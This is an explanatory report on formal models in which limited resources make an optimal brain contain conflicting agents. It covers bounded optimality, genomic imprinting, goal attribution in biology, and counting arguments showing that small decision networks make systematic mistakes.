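# Formal models in which limited resources make an optimal brain contain conflicting agents

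## Why conflict inside a mind built for one purpose is a puzzle

A person or animal is in internal conflict when it behaves as if different parts of it were pursuing different goals. A hungry bird hops towards crumbs near a cat, backs off, and hops forward again. A man who has resolved to save money spends it and regrets it the same evening. Many theories of such behaviour in psychology, economics and biology divide the individual into several decision-makers, such as reason and passion, or a planner who looks years ahead and a doer who considers only the present. *The Selfish Goal* (2014), a psychological model, treats a person's goals as processes that can steer behaviour in contradictory directions, each promoting its own completion but not necessarily the person's overall interests.

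Evolutionary theory makes this division look odd. Natural selection favours organisms that leave more surviving offspring, a quantity biologists call fitness. If selection acts only on the whole organism, the parts of its brain share one fate. When the animal starves, the circuits that produce caution die along with those that produce boldness. No part can gain at the others' expense, so we would expect them to cooperate. David Haig, an evolutionary biologist at Harvard, uses indecision to illustrate the problem in Edge's *GENOMIC IMPRINTING*, a first-person account of his research. If the mind were purely a "fitness-maximizing computer with a single fitness function", he argues, the paralysis that people often feel before a hard choice would make no sense. Such a choice can use up a person's energy for a whole day, even when either option would have been better than delaying.

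In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) accept that conflict looks "maladaptive relative to a seamless decision-making process", but argue mathematically that the best system possible under natural physiological limits can contain conflict.

The philosopher David Spurrett, in *Does Intragenomic conflict predict Intrapersonal Conflict?*, distinguishes two claims that the puzzle conflates, one about behaviour and one about machinery. The claim about behaviour is that selection pushes an animal's choices towards whatever serves its fitness. Ecologists who accept this look for a "common currency" in which to compare, for example, a minute of feeding with a minute of watching for predators. The claim about machinery is that the animal achieves such behaviour by computing a value for every option on a single scale and picking the highest. Many ecologists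 accept the claim about behaviour and stay neutral about the machinery. Their neutrality is justified, because selection acts on what an organism does and on the resources needed to build and run its brain. Two brains that produce the same behaviour with the same resources have the same fitness, even if they work differently. Expecting a seamless process therefore requires a further assumption, that internal conflict wastes time or energy, or leads to wrong decisions, and has no benefits.

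### What counts as conflict

In this report, the *whole's objective* is the single measure used to judge the complete decision system, such as expected offspring for an animal or payoff for a machine. A *part* is a component with its own inputs and outputs, such as a circuit that receives signals from the eye and sends commands to the legs. A part is an *agent* if we can describe its behaviour as pursuing an objective of its own, even if it has no awareness or intention. Two agents are in *conflict* if, in some situations, what serves one's objective harms the other's, even if both favour the same action most of the time. A *resource limit* is a bound on the computing elements, memory, energy, information or learning time the system can use.

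Two systems in a brain can favour different actions without being in conflict. Many theories of cognition describe a fast habit system that uses few resources and a slow planning system that uses many, and the two will sometimes disagree about what to do. But as Spurrett points out, theorists generally do not treat them as having separate interests. The systems divide the labour of serving one interest, each with its own resource demands and typical errors, and the organism's problem is to use the planner only where the benefit justifies the extra time and resources.

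Parts can have opposing effects without being in conflict. Animals typically sense temperature with separate receptors for too hot and too cold. Spurrett thinks it is plainly muddled to suppose that one set of receptors serves an interest in being cold and the other an interest in being hot. The animal has a single interest in staying within a temperature range, and it has two detectors because it can leave that range in two ways. He counts parts as genuinely in conflict only if they have incompatible preferences about what the whole does or how it spends its resources, and some means of expressing those preferences.

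Parts can also disagree about facts. Suppose two circuits both serve survival, but one has evidence that a rustle is the wind and the other has evidence that it is a fox, so the first favors staying and the second favors fleeing. Pooling their evidence would end the disagreement, because both rank the outcomes the same way. Agents in conflict could share all their evidence and still favor different actions, because they rank the outcomes differently.

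### The best program that a machine can run

To ask whether the best brain contains conflict, one needs a meaning for "best" that takes account of limits. Two computer scientists, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, supply one. (They use "agent" for the complete decision system, which is the whole in the terms above.) They begin with a system seen from outside. An agent function *f* is a complete rule of behaviour: for every possible history of perceptions, it gives an action. A perfectly rational system has the best rule there is,

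f_opt = argmax over f of V(f, **E**),

where "argmax" means the choice that makes the following quantity largest, **E** is the set of environments the system might face, with a probability for each, and V is the expected score.

Nothing in this definition limits computation, and it yields a short proof that an unlimited system never needs conflict. A divided system, however many conflicting agents it contains, still turns each history of perceptions into some action, so it also has an agent function, f_div. Since f_opt is the best of all agent functions, V(f_opt, **E**) ≥ V(f_div, **E**). The divided system can therefore match the single maximiser but never beat it. A divided system might happen to behave exactly as f_opt does, so the proof does not rule out conflict in a perfect system. It does show that the division brings no benefit, so if running it has any disadvantage, however slight,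 the divided system does worse than the single maximiser.

The trouble is that in any non-trivial environment no real machine behaves as f_opt prescribes. Russell and Subramanian give the case of a personal computer that plays tournament chess against grandmasters. One can write a program that searches the game to its end and finds the best move in each position, but the program will still be searching when its clock runs out. They therefore move the maximisation from rules of behaviour to programs, and call a system *bounded optimal* if it runs the program

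l* = argmax over l in L_M of V(l, M, **E**).

Here M is the machine, the fixed hardware that runs a program step by step. L_M is the set of all programs that M can run, and l is any one of them. V(l, M, **E**) is the expected score when M runs l in the environments **E**. The whole's objective enters through V. Russell and Subramanian write it as a utility function U, which assigns a number to each possible history of the world, and for a single environment E they define

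V(l, M, E) = U(effects(Agent(l, M), E)),

where Agent(l, M) is the rule of behaviour that the program produces on that machine, and "effects" stands for the history that this behaviour brings about. A chess computer with 8 megabytes of program memory, which is 2^26 bits, can hold 2^(2^26) different programs. Only a small fraction of them play legal chess, but one or more must have the best expected result under tournament rules, and any of those qualifies as l* even though nobody can say what it looks like.

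In this definition, U is outside the system. Some designs represent the utility function explicitly, but Russell and Subramanian say this is not required, so a bounded-optimal program could in principle consist of parts that pursue something else. The definition also ranks programs, which have an internal structure, whereas perfect rationality ranked only outward behaviour. The short proof above fails here because M may be unable to implement f_opt. Among the programs M can run, the best divided one might behave in a way that no undivided one can match.

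Limited resources alone do not guarantee conflict. Russell and Subramanian work out some cases in which a program is a sequence of decision procedures, each with a running time t and a quality q, and the machine acts on the recommendation of the best procedure it has completed. If the deadline is known, a bounded-optimal program is a single procedure, the highest-quality one that finishes in time. If each unit of time instead lowers the score by a fixed amount c, the bounded-optimal program is the single procedure with the largest q − ct. Running a quick, rough procedure before a slow, good one can help only when the deadline is unpredictable, and even then both procedures aim at the same score. In these cases, scarce time produces at most a division of labour. Whether another shortage produces conflict depends on which resource is short.

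### An illustration: approach or avoid

An invented example shows how two opposed parts of a brain can still do well. An animal finds food of value v, either 2 or 6, in a place where the danger would do it harm c, either 1 or 5. All four combinations are equally likely. Approaching yields v − c and avoiding yields 0. One part of the animal's brain responds only to v and pushes for approach with strength v, while another responds only to c and pushes for avoidance with strength c. The animal does whatever the stronger push favors.

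| Food value v | Danger cost c | Payoff for approaching | Winning push | Payoff earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | approach | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | −3 | avoid | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | approach | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | approach | 1 |

The average is (1 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 1.75. An animal that always approached would average (1 − 3 + 5 + 1)/4 = 1, and one that always avoided would average 0. A single controller that can read only one signal averages at most 1.5 over the four cases, whichever signal it reads. If it reads v, it does best to approach when v is 6, which yields 3 on average, and to avoid when v is 2, because approaching would then lose 1 on average. If it reads c, it does best to approach when c is 1 and avoid when c is 5.

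The two parts are in conflict by the definition above. The first can be described as pursuing food and the second as pursuing safety, and when v is 6 and c is 5, approaching serves the first objective and harms the second. Yet the pair makes the right choice every time. A single controller that could read both signals and subtract one from the other would also earn 1.75, which is the tie that the proof allows. The opposed pair has an advantage only if some limit prevents any one part from reading both signals but still allows the two pushes to be compared. Arguably, a device that compares the pushes already reads both signals indirectly, so a model meant to derive conflict from scarcity has to state exactly what its limit rules out.

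One could also describe the two parts as detectors, like the receptors for heat and cold, that measure the two terms of one sum. The arithmetic doesn't show which description is better. But the opposition helps only if each part pushes in proportion to the value it measures. If the food part always pushed with strength 6, whatever the food was worth, it would always outweigh the danger part, the animal would always approach, and the average would drop to 1. If the danger part always pushed with strength 7, the animal would never eat and would gain nothing. The example assumes that the pushes are proportional, and it also assumes the two opposed parts instead of deriving them.

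### Explanations on which conflict is not optimal

Internal conflict can also be explained without resource limits. Either the organism has no single objective to optimise, or its brain has fallen short of the optimum. Both explanations are compatible with the argument that an optimal brain with a single objective would have no internal conflict. Haig, in a 2006 essay that Spurrett discusses, allows that some inner conflict may be only apparent and that some may come from trade-offs with other design goals. His most distinctive suggestion is that some of it is a real disagreement over ultimate ends.

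Haig (2008), in *Kinship Asymmetries and the Divided Self*, traces this disagreement to genes. Some genes are active to a different degree depending on which parent they came from, which is called genomic imprinting. Haig explains imprinting as the result of an evolutionary conflict between an individual's maternal and paternal genes over relatives who are more likely to carry copies of one set than of the other. In the simplest case, Bob can help a half-sibling on his mother's side, at a cost C to himself and a benefit B to the half-sibling. A gene that Bob inherited from his mother has one chance in two of being present in the half-sibling, so it gains from the help if B > 2C. The half-sibling carries no copy of the genes Bob inherited from his father, so those genes lose from any help he gives. The two sets therefore have opposed interests whenever B > 2C > 0. If a gene's effects could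 not depend on which parent it came from, it would have one chance in four of being present in the half-sibling, and the condition for all of Bob's genes would be B > 4C.

Spurrett accepts this arithmetic but doubts that it produces agents in the brain, because a conflict over how to build a system does not put a conflict inside the system. Paternal genes may favour more crying in an infant, to get more from the mother, and maternal genes may favour less, but the baby still has one definite tendency to cry. In mice, the effects of a growth-promoting gene active in the father's copy and a growth-limiting gene active in the mother's largely cancel out, and the mouse still has one definite size. Spurrett does think it plausible that genes could shift the balance between brain systems that already exist for other reasons, which would make those systems stand-ins for the genes' interests. In Edge,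 Haig himself calls his account of indecision "very speculative".

Another possible explanation is that design faults accumulate, because evolution works by small changes to what is already there. *Gary Marcus's Kluge and the benchmark of perfection* describes the idea behind Marcus's book, which is that a species can get stuck at a local peak of fitness when every path to a higher peak first lowers its fitness. The economist Jeffrey Ely (2011), in *Kludged*, defines a kludge as a marginal adaptation that compensates for a basic inefficiency in a design without removing it. In his model, behaviour can remain suboptimal forever even though arbitrarily large innovations keep occurring. Getting from kludges to conflict takes a further argument, because a single badly wired controller can be inefficient with no agents inside it. A feature that looks like a kludge may also turn out to be a trade-off,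 in which improving one thing makes another worse.

The remaining explanation is that people's surroundings have changed. *Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers* illustrates it with the taste for sugar and fat. Fifty thousand years ago, that taste led people to the scarcest and most critical foods. Today it leads them to ice cream, which can conflict with a plan to stay healthy. Bisin and Iantchev (2010), in *Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures*, describe formal economic models of this idea by Dasgupta and Maskin (2005) and by Netzer (2009). In these models, a person develops several "selves" in response to particular choices that human populations probably faced in their evolutionary past. The selves do not conflict at the models' evolutionary equilibrium, and the conflict that people show now is a remnant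 of that past. An animal that still lives where its ancestors evolved should then show no internal conflict, so steady conflict in such an animal would count against the explanation.

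## Livnat and Pippenger's model of an optimal brain with conflicting agents

If Livnat and Pippenger are right about optimal brains, an animal could be in steady conflict with itself even if it still lives where its ancestors evolved. In the abstract of their article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, they write that an optimal system "can involve" agents that are "selfish" and in conflict with one another. They don't describe the construction there or specify a limit or task, but a good deal still follows from the form of the result. Any model of this kind also raises the harder question of whether "selfish" is the right word for parts of a system that has one purpose.

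### How much the result claims

The puzzle about inner conflict rests on the assumption that no system optimal for one purpose contains conflicting agents. To refute it, Livnat and Pippenger need only one example of a task and a limit for which an optimal system contains such agents. By writing "can involve", they claim only that such a case exists. Their result does not show that most optimal brains contain conflict, or that any particular conflict in a real animal is there because it is optimal. The result would still hold if a biologist found a species with no inner conflict.

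On its weakest reading, the result says only that some optimal system contains conflict, which would hardly be news. The programs that a machine can run are either divided, meaning that they contain agents in conflict, or undivided. Let V_div and V_und be the best expected scores that divided and undivided programs reach. The weakest reading is true even if V_div = V_und. But a divided system can tie with a single maximiser even when resources are unlimited, so the physiological limits contribute nothing on this reading. They matter only if V_div > V_und, which means that every undivided program within the limit does worse than the best divided one.

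Livnat and Pippenger start from the complaint that conflict looks maladaptive. Showing that a divided brain can do as well as an undivided one would answer that complaint, because it would mean that conflict can be harmless. But only a strict advantage would explain why conflict exists, since selection would favour neither design if they tied. Livnat and Pippenger make their result depend on limited resources, so they are more naturally read as claiming a strict advantage.

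In the sequel, *Systematic mistakes are likely in bounded optimal decision-making systems*, Livnat and Pippenger (2008) conclude that the best possible decision-makers make systematic mistakes on almost all behavioural tasks. This does not establish how often the best system contains conflicting agents, as it does in the 2006 result, because a network can make predictable mistakes without any agents inside it. For example, a pocket calculator that rounds every figure down makes errors in a predictable direction but has no conflicting agents.

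Whatever the details of the model, division gives no advantage once B, the budget of the scarce resource, is large enough for an undivided program to carry out f_opt, the perfectly rational rule of behaviour. Every program that fits into a small budget also fits into a larger one, so V_div and V_und never fall as B grows, and neither can exceed the score of f_opt. Once an undivided program can carry out f_opt, V_und equals that score, so the advantage of division, V_div − V_und, is zero or less.

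The approach-or-avoid example, which is not Livnat and Pippenger's, follows this pattern. An animal with room for only one part that reads one signal has no second part to conflict with. With room for two such parts and a comparison of their pushes, the divided design has an advantage of 0.25. With room for one part that reads both signals, that advantage disappears. In this example, conflict helps only when the amount of room is in a middle range. A real brain is unlikely to exceed that range if Russell and Subramanian are right that no real machine can do what f_opt prescribes in a non-trivial environment.

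### Conflict in a collective whose members share one fate

Livnat and Pippenger draw the corollary that conflict can emerge within a collective even when natural selection acts only on the level of the collective. The parts of a brain form a collective, and selection acts on them only together. If the best collective can contain conflict, then selection for better collectives can favour one that does. The members could also be the cells of a body or the workers of an insect colony, since the argument does not depend on their being neurons.

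Biologists usually explain conflict inside a collective by the separate reproductive interests of its members. *The resolution of evolutionary conflicts within species* (2024), which surveys a journal's special feature, attributes such conflict to separate sexes and to genes and individuals with different fitness optima. Most resolutions leave these causes in place. An organism may silence a transposon, a piece of DNA that copies itself around the genome, but many other transposons remain. A few mechanisms change the incentives more directly. Many animals, for example, develop from a single cell and separate the cells that can become eggs or sperm from those that build the rest of the body. Cells that share their genes and leave no descendants of their own have little to gain from competing, although some still do, as in cancer.

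If Livnat and Pippenger are right, such mechanisms would not reduce the conflict in their model, because it does not come from separate reproductive interests. Brain circuits have no offspring. A body of genetically identical cells, with no cancer and no transposons, could still have a brain with conflicting agents.

The corollary also implies that conflict among a collective's members does not by itself prove that selection is at work below the level of the collective. A biologist who sees members of a colony working against each other would ordinarily look for differences in relatedness and ask which members gain descendants from the conflict. If the corollary holds, there might be no such members. The colony might instead be short of some resource, such as communication between its workers, and a colony with opposed workers might be the best that selection can produce within that limit.

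Much depends on the meaning of "conflict", on which biologists disagree. *Considering internal conflict in the face of natural product biosynthesis* (2026), a paper on the evolution of gene clusters, notes the lack of a general definition and defines conflict as genes or cell types driving their own reproduction in ways that may conflict with the fitness of the organism. Under this definition, two circuits in a brain can never be in conflict, so the corollary is false by definition. *Inductive Game Theory and the Dynamics of Animal Conflict* (2010) uses a wider definition, in which conflict arises whenever the interests of a system's components are not fully aligned, and this includes circuits if they have interests.

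A brain design can also be optimal without ever evolving. In Ely's model of kludges, behaviour can stay below the optimum forever. The corollary is only that conflict *can* emerge, so one case in which selection reaches a divided optimum would make it true. But evidence that any real animal's brain is near the optimum would have to come from outside the theorem.

### Why every part of an optimal design serves the whole

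A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that there is any conflict. On this view, the parts of an optimal system do different jobs for the system and have no opposed goals, and we merely describe some of those jobs as selfish. A short proof gives the sceptic considerable support.

Suppose that a design has n parts, and that part i follows a rule g_i that turns its inputs into outputs. Let F be the set of all combinations of rules (g_1, ..., g_n) that fit within the resource limit, and let V be the whole's objective. The best design is

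g* = argmax over g in F of V(g).

Now give part i some other rule h, leave the remaining parts as they are, and suppose that the altered design still fits within the limit. It is then itself one of the designs in F. Since g* has the highest score in F,

V(h, g*_−i) ≤ V(g*),

where g*_−i stands for the rules of all the parts other than i. So nobody could raise the whole's score by changing part i alone. Game theorists call a rule with this property a *best response* to the rules of the others. The proof makes no assumption about the task, about which resource is scarce or about what goes on inside a part. It also holds for several parts changed at once, as long as the new design respects the limit.

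The approach-or-avoid animal illustrates the proof. The danger part pushes with strength 1 when the danger is mild and 5 when it is serious. When the food is worth 2, a push between 1 and 5 from the food part makes the animal approach in the mild danger and avoid the serious one, for a total payoff of 1 over the two cases. A push above 5 would make it approach both times, for a total of 1 − 3 = −2, and a push below 1 would yield nothing. When the food is worth 6, a push above 5 yields 5 + 1 = 6, a push between 1 and 5 yields 5, and a weaker one yields nothing. The food part's actual pushes, 2 and 6, are in the best range each time, and so are the danger part's pushes by the same calculation.

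So we can treat each part of an optimal design as a player in a game whose payoff is the score of the whole, and no player could do better by changing its own rule. *14.1 Multiagent Framework*, a textbook chapter on systems with several agents, counts agents that share a utility function as fully cooperative. By that definition, every part of every optimal design can be described as a fully cooperative agent, including any selfish agents Livnat and Pippenger have found.

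The converse does not hold, because a design can be bad even when no part could improve it by changing alone. Suppose the danger part always pushes with strength 7, while the food part never pushes and could push no harder than 6. The animal then never eats. If only the food part changes, it still loses every contest, and if only the danger part changes, nothing pushes the animal forward. The average stays at 0, although changing both parts together could raise it to 1.75. Getting stuck is the usual outcome when the parts have separate objectives. *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* (2023) describes a simple model of a social network in which each agent maximises its own utility, and conflicting interests generally keep the agents from reaching the arrangement with the highest total utility.

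The proof is also compatible with a rival description of the same animal, in which the two parts are fully competitive agents. Suppose that neither part can push harder than the signal it receives, so the food part can push at most v and the danger part at most c. Let the food part score v whenever the animal approaches, and let the danger part score c whenever the animal avoids. Each part then does best, by its own score, to push as hard as it can, so their pushes are v and c, as in the optimal design. This game is fully competitive in the textbook's sense because the food part scores only when the danger part does not.

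So the same two parts, making the same four choices, fit both the fully cooperative and the fully competitive descriptions. An observer who saw the animal only in those four situations, however often, could not tell which description applied.

The competitive description requires the ceiling, because without it a part that pursued only food would always outweigh the danger part. An optimal design can contain such a part only if something else restrains it.

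### Changing the design to find out what a part pursues

If ordinary behaviour cannot distinguish the two descriptions, changing the design may. Removing the danger part gives the food part sole control, so the animal always approaches and its average falls from 1.75 to 1.

Some of that loss comes from missing information rather than from the part's goals. A part that reads only the food signal would make mistakes about danger even if it served the whole's objective. The animal would then average 1.5, so missing information accounts only for the drop from 1.75 to 1.5. The further drop to 1 comes from what the part does with the information it has. This second drop is larger for the danger part, which never lets the animal eat when it has sole control. The animal then averages 0, although a part that read only the danger signal and served the whole could also have earned 1.5.

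This is a good reply to the sceptic, but it shows only that the food part does not pursue the whole's payoff, not that it pursues food. A simple device that always pushes with strength v, whatever happens, would also make the animal approach every time.

A further change distinguishes the device from the agent. Each of the danger part's pushes rises by 2, to 3 and 7, and the ceiling on the food part rises to 10. The table gives the animal's average payoff with three kinds of food part. The figures assume that any part able to adjust has had time to learn how hard its partner now pushes.

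| Food part | Original design | Danger part removed | Danger pushes 3 or 7, food ceiling 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pushes with strength v | 1.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Gets as much food as it can | 1.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Raises the whole's payoff as far as it can | 1.75 | 1.5 | 1.75 |

In the last column, the fixed device wins only when the food is worth 6 and the danger is mild, which yields 5/4 = 1.25. The part that maximizes food uses its new freedom to push with strength 10 in every case. The part that serves the whole pushes with strength 4 for the poor food and 8 for the good food, which restores the animal's original choices.

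The test is close to an old criterion for goals in biology. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, describes two features that the philosopher Ernest Nagel looked for in a goal-directed system. It can reach its goal by different routes and from different starting points (plasticity), and it compensates for disturbances that would throw it off course (persistence). Nagel's example was the way the body keeps the water content of blood at about 90 per cent. He did not count the knee reflex as goal-directed, although the body is just as surely programmed for it. A food part that always pushes with strength v is more like the knee reflex. The textbook chapter similarly treats anything that does not act strategically as part of nature, along with the rest of an agent's surroundings. For the danger part, a fixed food part would be one more fact about the world, like a slope.

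The biologist Ernst Mayr held instead that a process is goal-directed if an evolved program guides it and encodes its endpoint. Nagel's main objection was that nobody can see the program, so we must recognise goals some other way. Okasha finds this unconvincing because it confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how people can tell that it is. The same distinction applies to the table. Raising the danger part's pushes gives us evidence about what the food part pursues, but it does not create that goal, and a neuroscientist who understood the wiring might not need the experiment.

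Selection acts mostly on designs as they stand, and in the table's first column all three animals do equally well. They will differ in fitness only if their parts require different amounts of resources, or if conditions change while the animal is alive. A part that raises the whole's payoff needs extra machinery to track how often danger comes and how hard its partner pushes. A tight budget therefore favours narrow parts, but it favours the fixed device most because that requires the fewest resources. For selection to favour an agent over a reflex, the animal must also live where the benefits of pursuing food flexibly outweigh the resources this takes. For example, a bird that meets a fence does better if something in its brain keeps looking for another way to the crumbs.

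### Unity of purpose

Biologists often treat a whole organism as if it were an agent. For example, they explain a cactus's spines as its strategy against animals that would eat it. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha set a condition for this way of thinking, which he called unity of purpose. An organism meets it when "its different traits have evolved because of their contributions to a single overall goal" (quoted in Wilson's review of the book), namely fitness. Okasha thinks that when an organism doesn't meet this condition, treating it as an agent makes it harder to understand.

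The system that Livnat and Pippenger describe fully meets Okasha's condition of unity of purpose, since it serves a single purpose by assumption, yet it can contain conflicting agents. Unity of purpose in this sense concerns why the parts are there and doesn't constrain what they then do to each other. Okasha supports his condition with a comparison to human psychology, where we need some unity of mind before we can usefully speak of what a person wants. An optimal brain with conflicting agents has the first kind of unity without the second, because its parts exist for a single purpose but work against each other. Imprinted genes may be the reverse case. Their interests differ, but if Spurrett is right, the baby they build has one definite tendency to cry.

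Okasha's own example of failed unity is male sterility in flowering plants. Some plants make no working pollen because of genes in their mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. We cannot call sterility a goal of the plant, but Okasha says we can call it a goal of the mitochondrial genes, because it promotes their presence in later generations. We can therefore identify the genes' goal by counting their copies. A brain circuit leaves no copies, so we have to infer its goal from what it does, including what it does when someone changes the circuits around it.

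In another respect, circuits are better candidates for agents than genes are. Okasha gives three biological grounds for calling something an agent: goal-directed behaviour, flexible response to surroundings, and adaptation. He points out that genes have only adaptations. A circuit that steers a bird around obstacles towards food could have all three.

Wilson, a philosopher at La Trobe University, doubts that unity of purpose can settle whether the agent is the organism or its parts. If the unity must be complete, a single trait that evolved for some other reason would destroy it, and hardly any organism would qualify, because conflicts between genes are so common. If unity comes in degrees, as it does in ordinary human beings, it doesn't tell us when to speak of the parts instead of the organism. We can always say that the plant *tolerates* sterility. Wilson makes a similar point about fire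 ants, whose workers kill queens that carry two copies of one form of a certain gene. Biologists speak of a selfish gene that eliminates its competitor, but the killing is also an act of whole ants. He concludes that we should move down to smaller agents only where we have to.

### When a part's goal explains anything

Wilson's rule is hard to meet for claims of inner conflict, because we can nearly always treat the whole animal as the agent. The description "the animal weighs food against danger" fits the approach-or-avoid animal perfectly in all four cases and is shorter than any account of two conflicting parts. As long as the design stays intact and the surroundings don't change, knowing the parts' goals doesn't improve the prediction.

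Describing the parts separately helps us predict behaviour when the design changes. Suppose an injury destroys the danger part. The animal will then approach food worth 2 despite a danger rated 5, as someone who knew what the food part did could have predicted. If we still assumed that the animal weighs food against danger, we would expect it to avoid the food. We could say afterwards that it has stopped caring about danger, but that would only record the new behaviour. If the food part were flexible, we would need a description that includes its goal to predict that it would push harder against a stronger partner or find a new route.

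*Metacognitive Control of Categorial Neurobehavioral Decision Systems*, a paper on impulsive and self-controlled choice, flatly rejects the idea of conflicting agents within a person. It explains wanting one thing now and another later as a single person facing different rewards and punishments on the two occasions. It calls supposing two agents "unnecessarily metaphysical", on the grounds that a person's interests cannot have utility functions of their own. The explanation is reasonable for changes over time, but it does not cover a conflict between parts that act at the same moment in the same situation, because the rewards have not changed. It is also unclear why a circuit could not have a utility function, if that means only a ranking of outcomes that predicts what the circuit will do. Only some circuits will behave consistently enough for such a ranking, and experiments can find out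 which.

A model can usefully assign goals to parts of the brain even if nobody thinks they have them. *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* (2025) treats brain regions as players in a game, while granting that they lack agency. Each region's payoff is its influence over other regions, subject to the brain's wiring and to how the others respond. Communication is optimal when no region can gain by changing its own communication alone, and this optimum can then be compared with real brains. Behavioural ecologists use game theory in a similar way. But such a calculation cannot show that regions are in conflict, because it assumes opposed payoffs from the start. Livnat and Pippenger make a stronger claim, since their system starts with one purpose and the analysis is supposed to show that selfish agents result.

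The sceptic's proof and Livnat and Pippenger's claim can both be right, because a function is different from a goal. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of plankton that move up and down in the water each day. Experiments with artificial light can show that the plankton keep the light around them roughly constant, so constant light is the goal of the movement. The benefit is something else. Wright thought it was a steady supply of oxygen, while Okasha thinks it more likely that the movement helps the plankton avoid predators. In either case, the plankton pursue something that only accompanies the benefit. Similarly, the proof that every part of an optimal design is a best response concerns function. It shows that no replacement for the part would do more for the whole, but it doesn't show what the part pursues. Two parts with the same ultimate function can pursue incompatible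 goals.

Function and goal are harder to separate for food than for light. Okasha points out that when a behaviour leads to one result, and that result leads to a further benefit, we can often call either of them the function. Eating helps cause survival, so a biologist could say that the function of the food part is to get food, which is also its goal. The danger part's function would be to avoid harm. This makes the conflict easier to state, but it gives the sceptic no new argument, because both functions still exist because of what they do for the whole animal.

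Attributing goals to parts of a brain best explains behaviour that errs consistently in one direction. If an animal always did what served its fitness, a biologist could describe it completely as one agent, and describing its parts would only be describing its anatomy. If hungry birds keep taking risks near cats that outweigh the benefit of the crumbs, and do so more the hungrier they are, then a part that pursues food explains their behaviour better than random miscalculation does. Another possible explanation is that a brain with too few components gets some cases wrong every time, whether or not any of its parts pursues a goal.

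## Why small decision networks make systematic mistakes on almost every task

Livnat and Pippenger (2008) analyse networks with many components, analogous to a brain's neurons, and limit how complex the network can be. They prove that for almost all behavioural tasks, and for a wide range of such limits, even the best network within the limit makes systematic mistakes.

### What makes a mistake systematic

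Livnat and Pippenger call a mistake systematic if it is repeatable and predictable within a given organism and does not come from uncertainty or missing information. This excludes the mistake of a bird that flees from a rustle in the leaves caused only by the wind, because the bird lacked information. It also excludes the mistake of a typist who hits the wrong key once in a thousand strokes, because that slip is random. Livnat and Pippenger also define systematic mistakes mathematically, intending to capture how behavioural scientists already use the idea.

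A simplified version, not taken from the paper, shows how the argument works. A task is a function f that assigns the right answer, 1 for approach or 0 for avoid, to every pattern of n yes-or-no signals. A network computes some function g of the same signals. It makes a systematic mistake on a pattern x if g(x) ≠ f(x). The pattern contains all the information needed for the right answer, and a network with fixed wiring repeats the mistake whenever x recurs.

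Suppose an animal receives three cues to the presence of food and should approach if at least two of them are present. Its network is a single gate, a component that turns two signals into one. The best such network gets six of the eight possible patterns of cues right. One network that does this makes the animal approach only if the first two cues are both present, so it misses the food whenever the third cue appears with just one of the others. The third cue reaches the animal's senses, but the animal lacks the machinery to use it because the gate has only two inputs.

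Adding randomness doesn't solve the problem. If a network picks at random among several wirings, its expected score is the average of their scores, which can't exceed the highest of them. At least one fixed wiring therefore does as well or better, and a fixed wiring makes the same mistakes repeatedly.

### Counting the networks and the tasks

In the 1940s, the mathematician Claude Shannon used a counting argument to show that most functions need enormous circuits, without identifying any particular function that does. The version below is an illustration, not Livnat and Pippenger's own proof, although they cite *Information theory and the complexity of boolean functions* and Shannon's founding paper on information theory.

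With 10 yes-or-no signals there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible patterns. A task gives one of two answers to each pattern, so there are 2^1,024 tasks. Now consider networks of 20 gates. Each gate follows one of 16 rules, because it must produce 0 or 1 for each of the four combinations of its two inputs. Each of those inputs can come from any of 30 places, namely the 10 signals and the 20 gates. The number of networks is therefore at most

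(16 × 30²)^20 ≈ 2^276.

This figure includes many networks more than once and some that don't work, so the true number is smaller. Each network computes one function, so all 20-gate networks together can perform fewer than one in 10^225 tasks without error. On every other task, even the best 20-gate network makes at least one systematic mistake.

We can extend the count to show that even the best 20-gate network usually makes far more than one mistake in the 1,024 patterns. There are fewer than 2^730 ways to choose up to 200 patterns out of 1,024, so each network is within 200 mistakes of fewer than 2^730 tasks. All the 20-gate networks combined are within 200 mistakes of at most 2^1,006 tasks, which is fewer than one in 250,000 of all possible tasks. On every other task, even the best network gets more than 200 patterns wrong, or over 19%. The best network never gets more than 512 wrong,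 because always giving the more common answer is right at least half the time.

The abstract of the 2008 article does not define "almost all" or "wide range". In the theory of circuits, the standard meaning of "almost all" is that the share of functions for which a claim holds approaches 1 as the number of inputs grows. The phrase refers to tasks, so a network that errs on almost all tasks may still handle most situations correctly in each one. "Wide range" can naturally be read as every limit up to a certain number of gates, since the counting argument applies to all of them. The table compares a number of gates too small for nearly every task with a number large enough for any task.

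| Yes-or-no signals | Too few for nearly every task | Enough for every task |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 gates | 781 gates |
| 20 | 30,000 gates | about 786,000 gates |
| 30 | 20 million gates | about 805 million gates |
| 40 | 15 billion gates | about 825 billion gates |

The middle column comes from the same count as before. The last column comes from building a lookup table. For 10 signals, 16 gates compute every possible function of two of them, and the other eight signals select the right result through 255 switches of three gates each. For a large number of signals n, more careful methods put the threshold near 2^n/n gates. This nearly doubles with each extra signal, so a network with billions of gates can still be small by this standard.

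The number of patterns a network gets wrong doesn't measure how much the mistakes matter. The whole's objective gives more weight to common situations and to those with high stakes, so a bounded-optimal network will tend to make its mistakes where they do the least harm. An animal could get 200 of 1,024 patterns wrong and lose almost nothing if it rarely met those patterns.

### Does nature set such hard tasks?

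One objection is that natural tasks are not random functions. In a random function, changing one signal reverses the right answer half the time, whereas food that is good to eat is usually still good when the light changes slightly. If most natural tasks are this regular, almost all the tasks that animals face could be among the rare functions that the theorem does not cover.

Weighing food against danger shows how strong the objection is. Suppose five of the 10 signals encode the food's value as a number from 0 to 31, and the other five encode the danger in the same way. The animal should approach if the food's value is higher than the danger. A network can compare the two numbers one binary digit at a time, starting with the lowest. The first comparison takes one gate and each of the other four takes four gates, for a total of 17. So a 20-gate network with no internal conflict can perform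 this task without mistakes.

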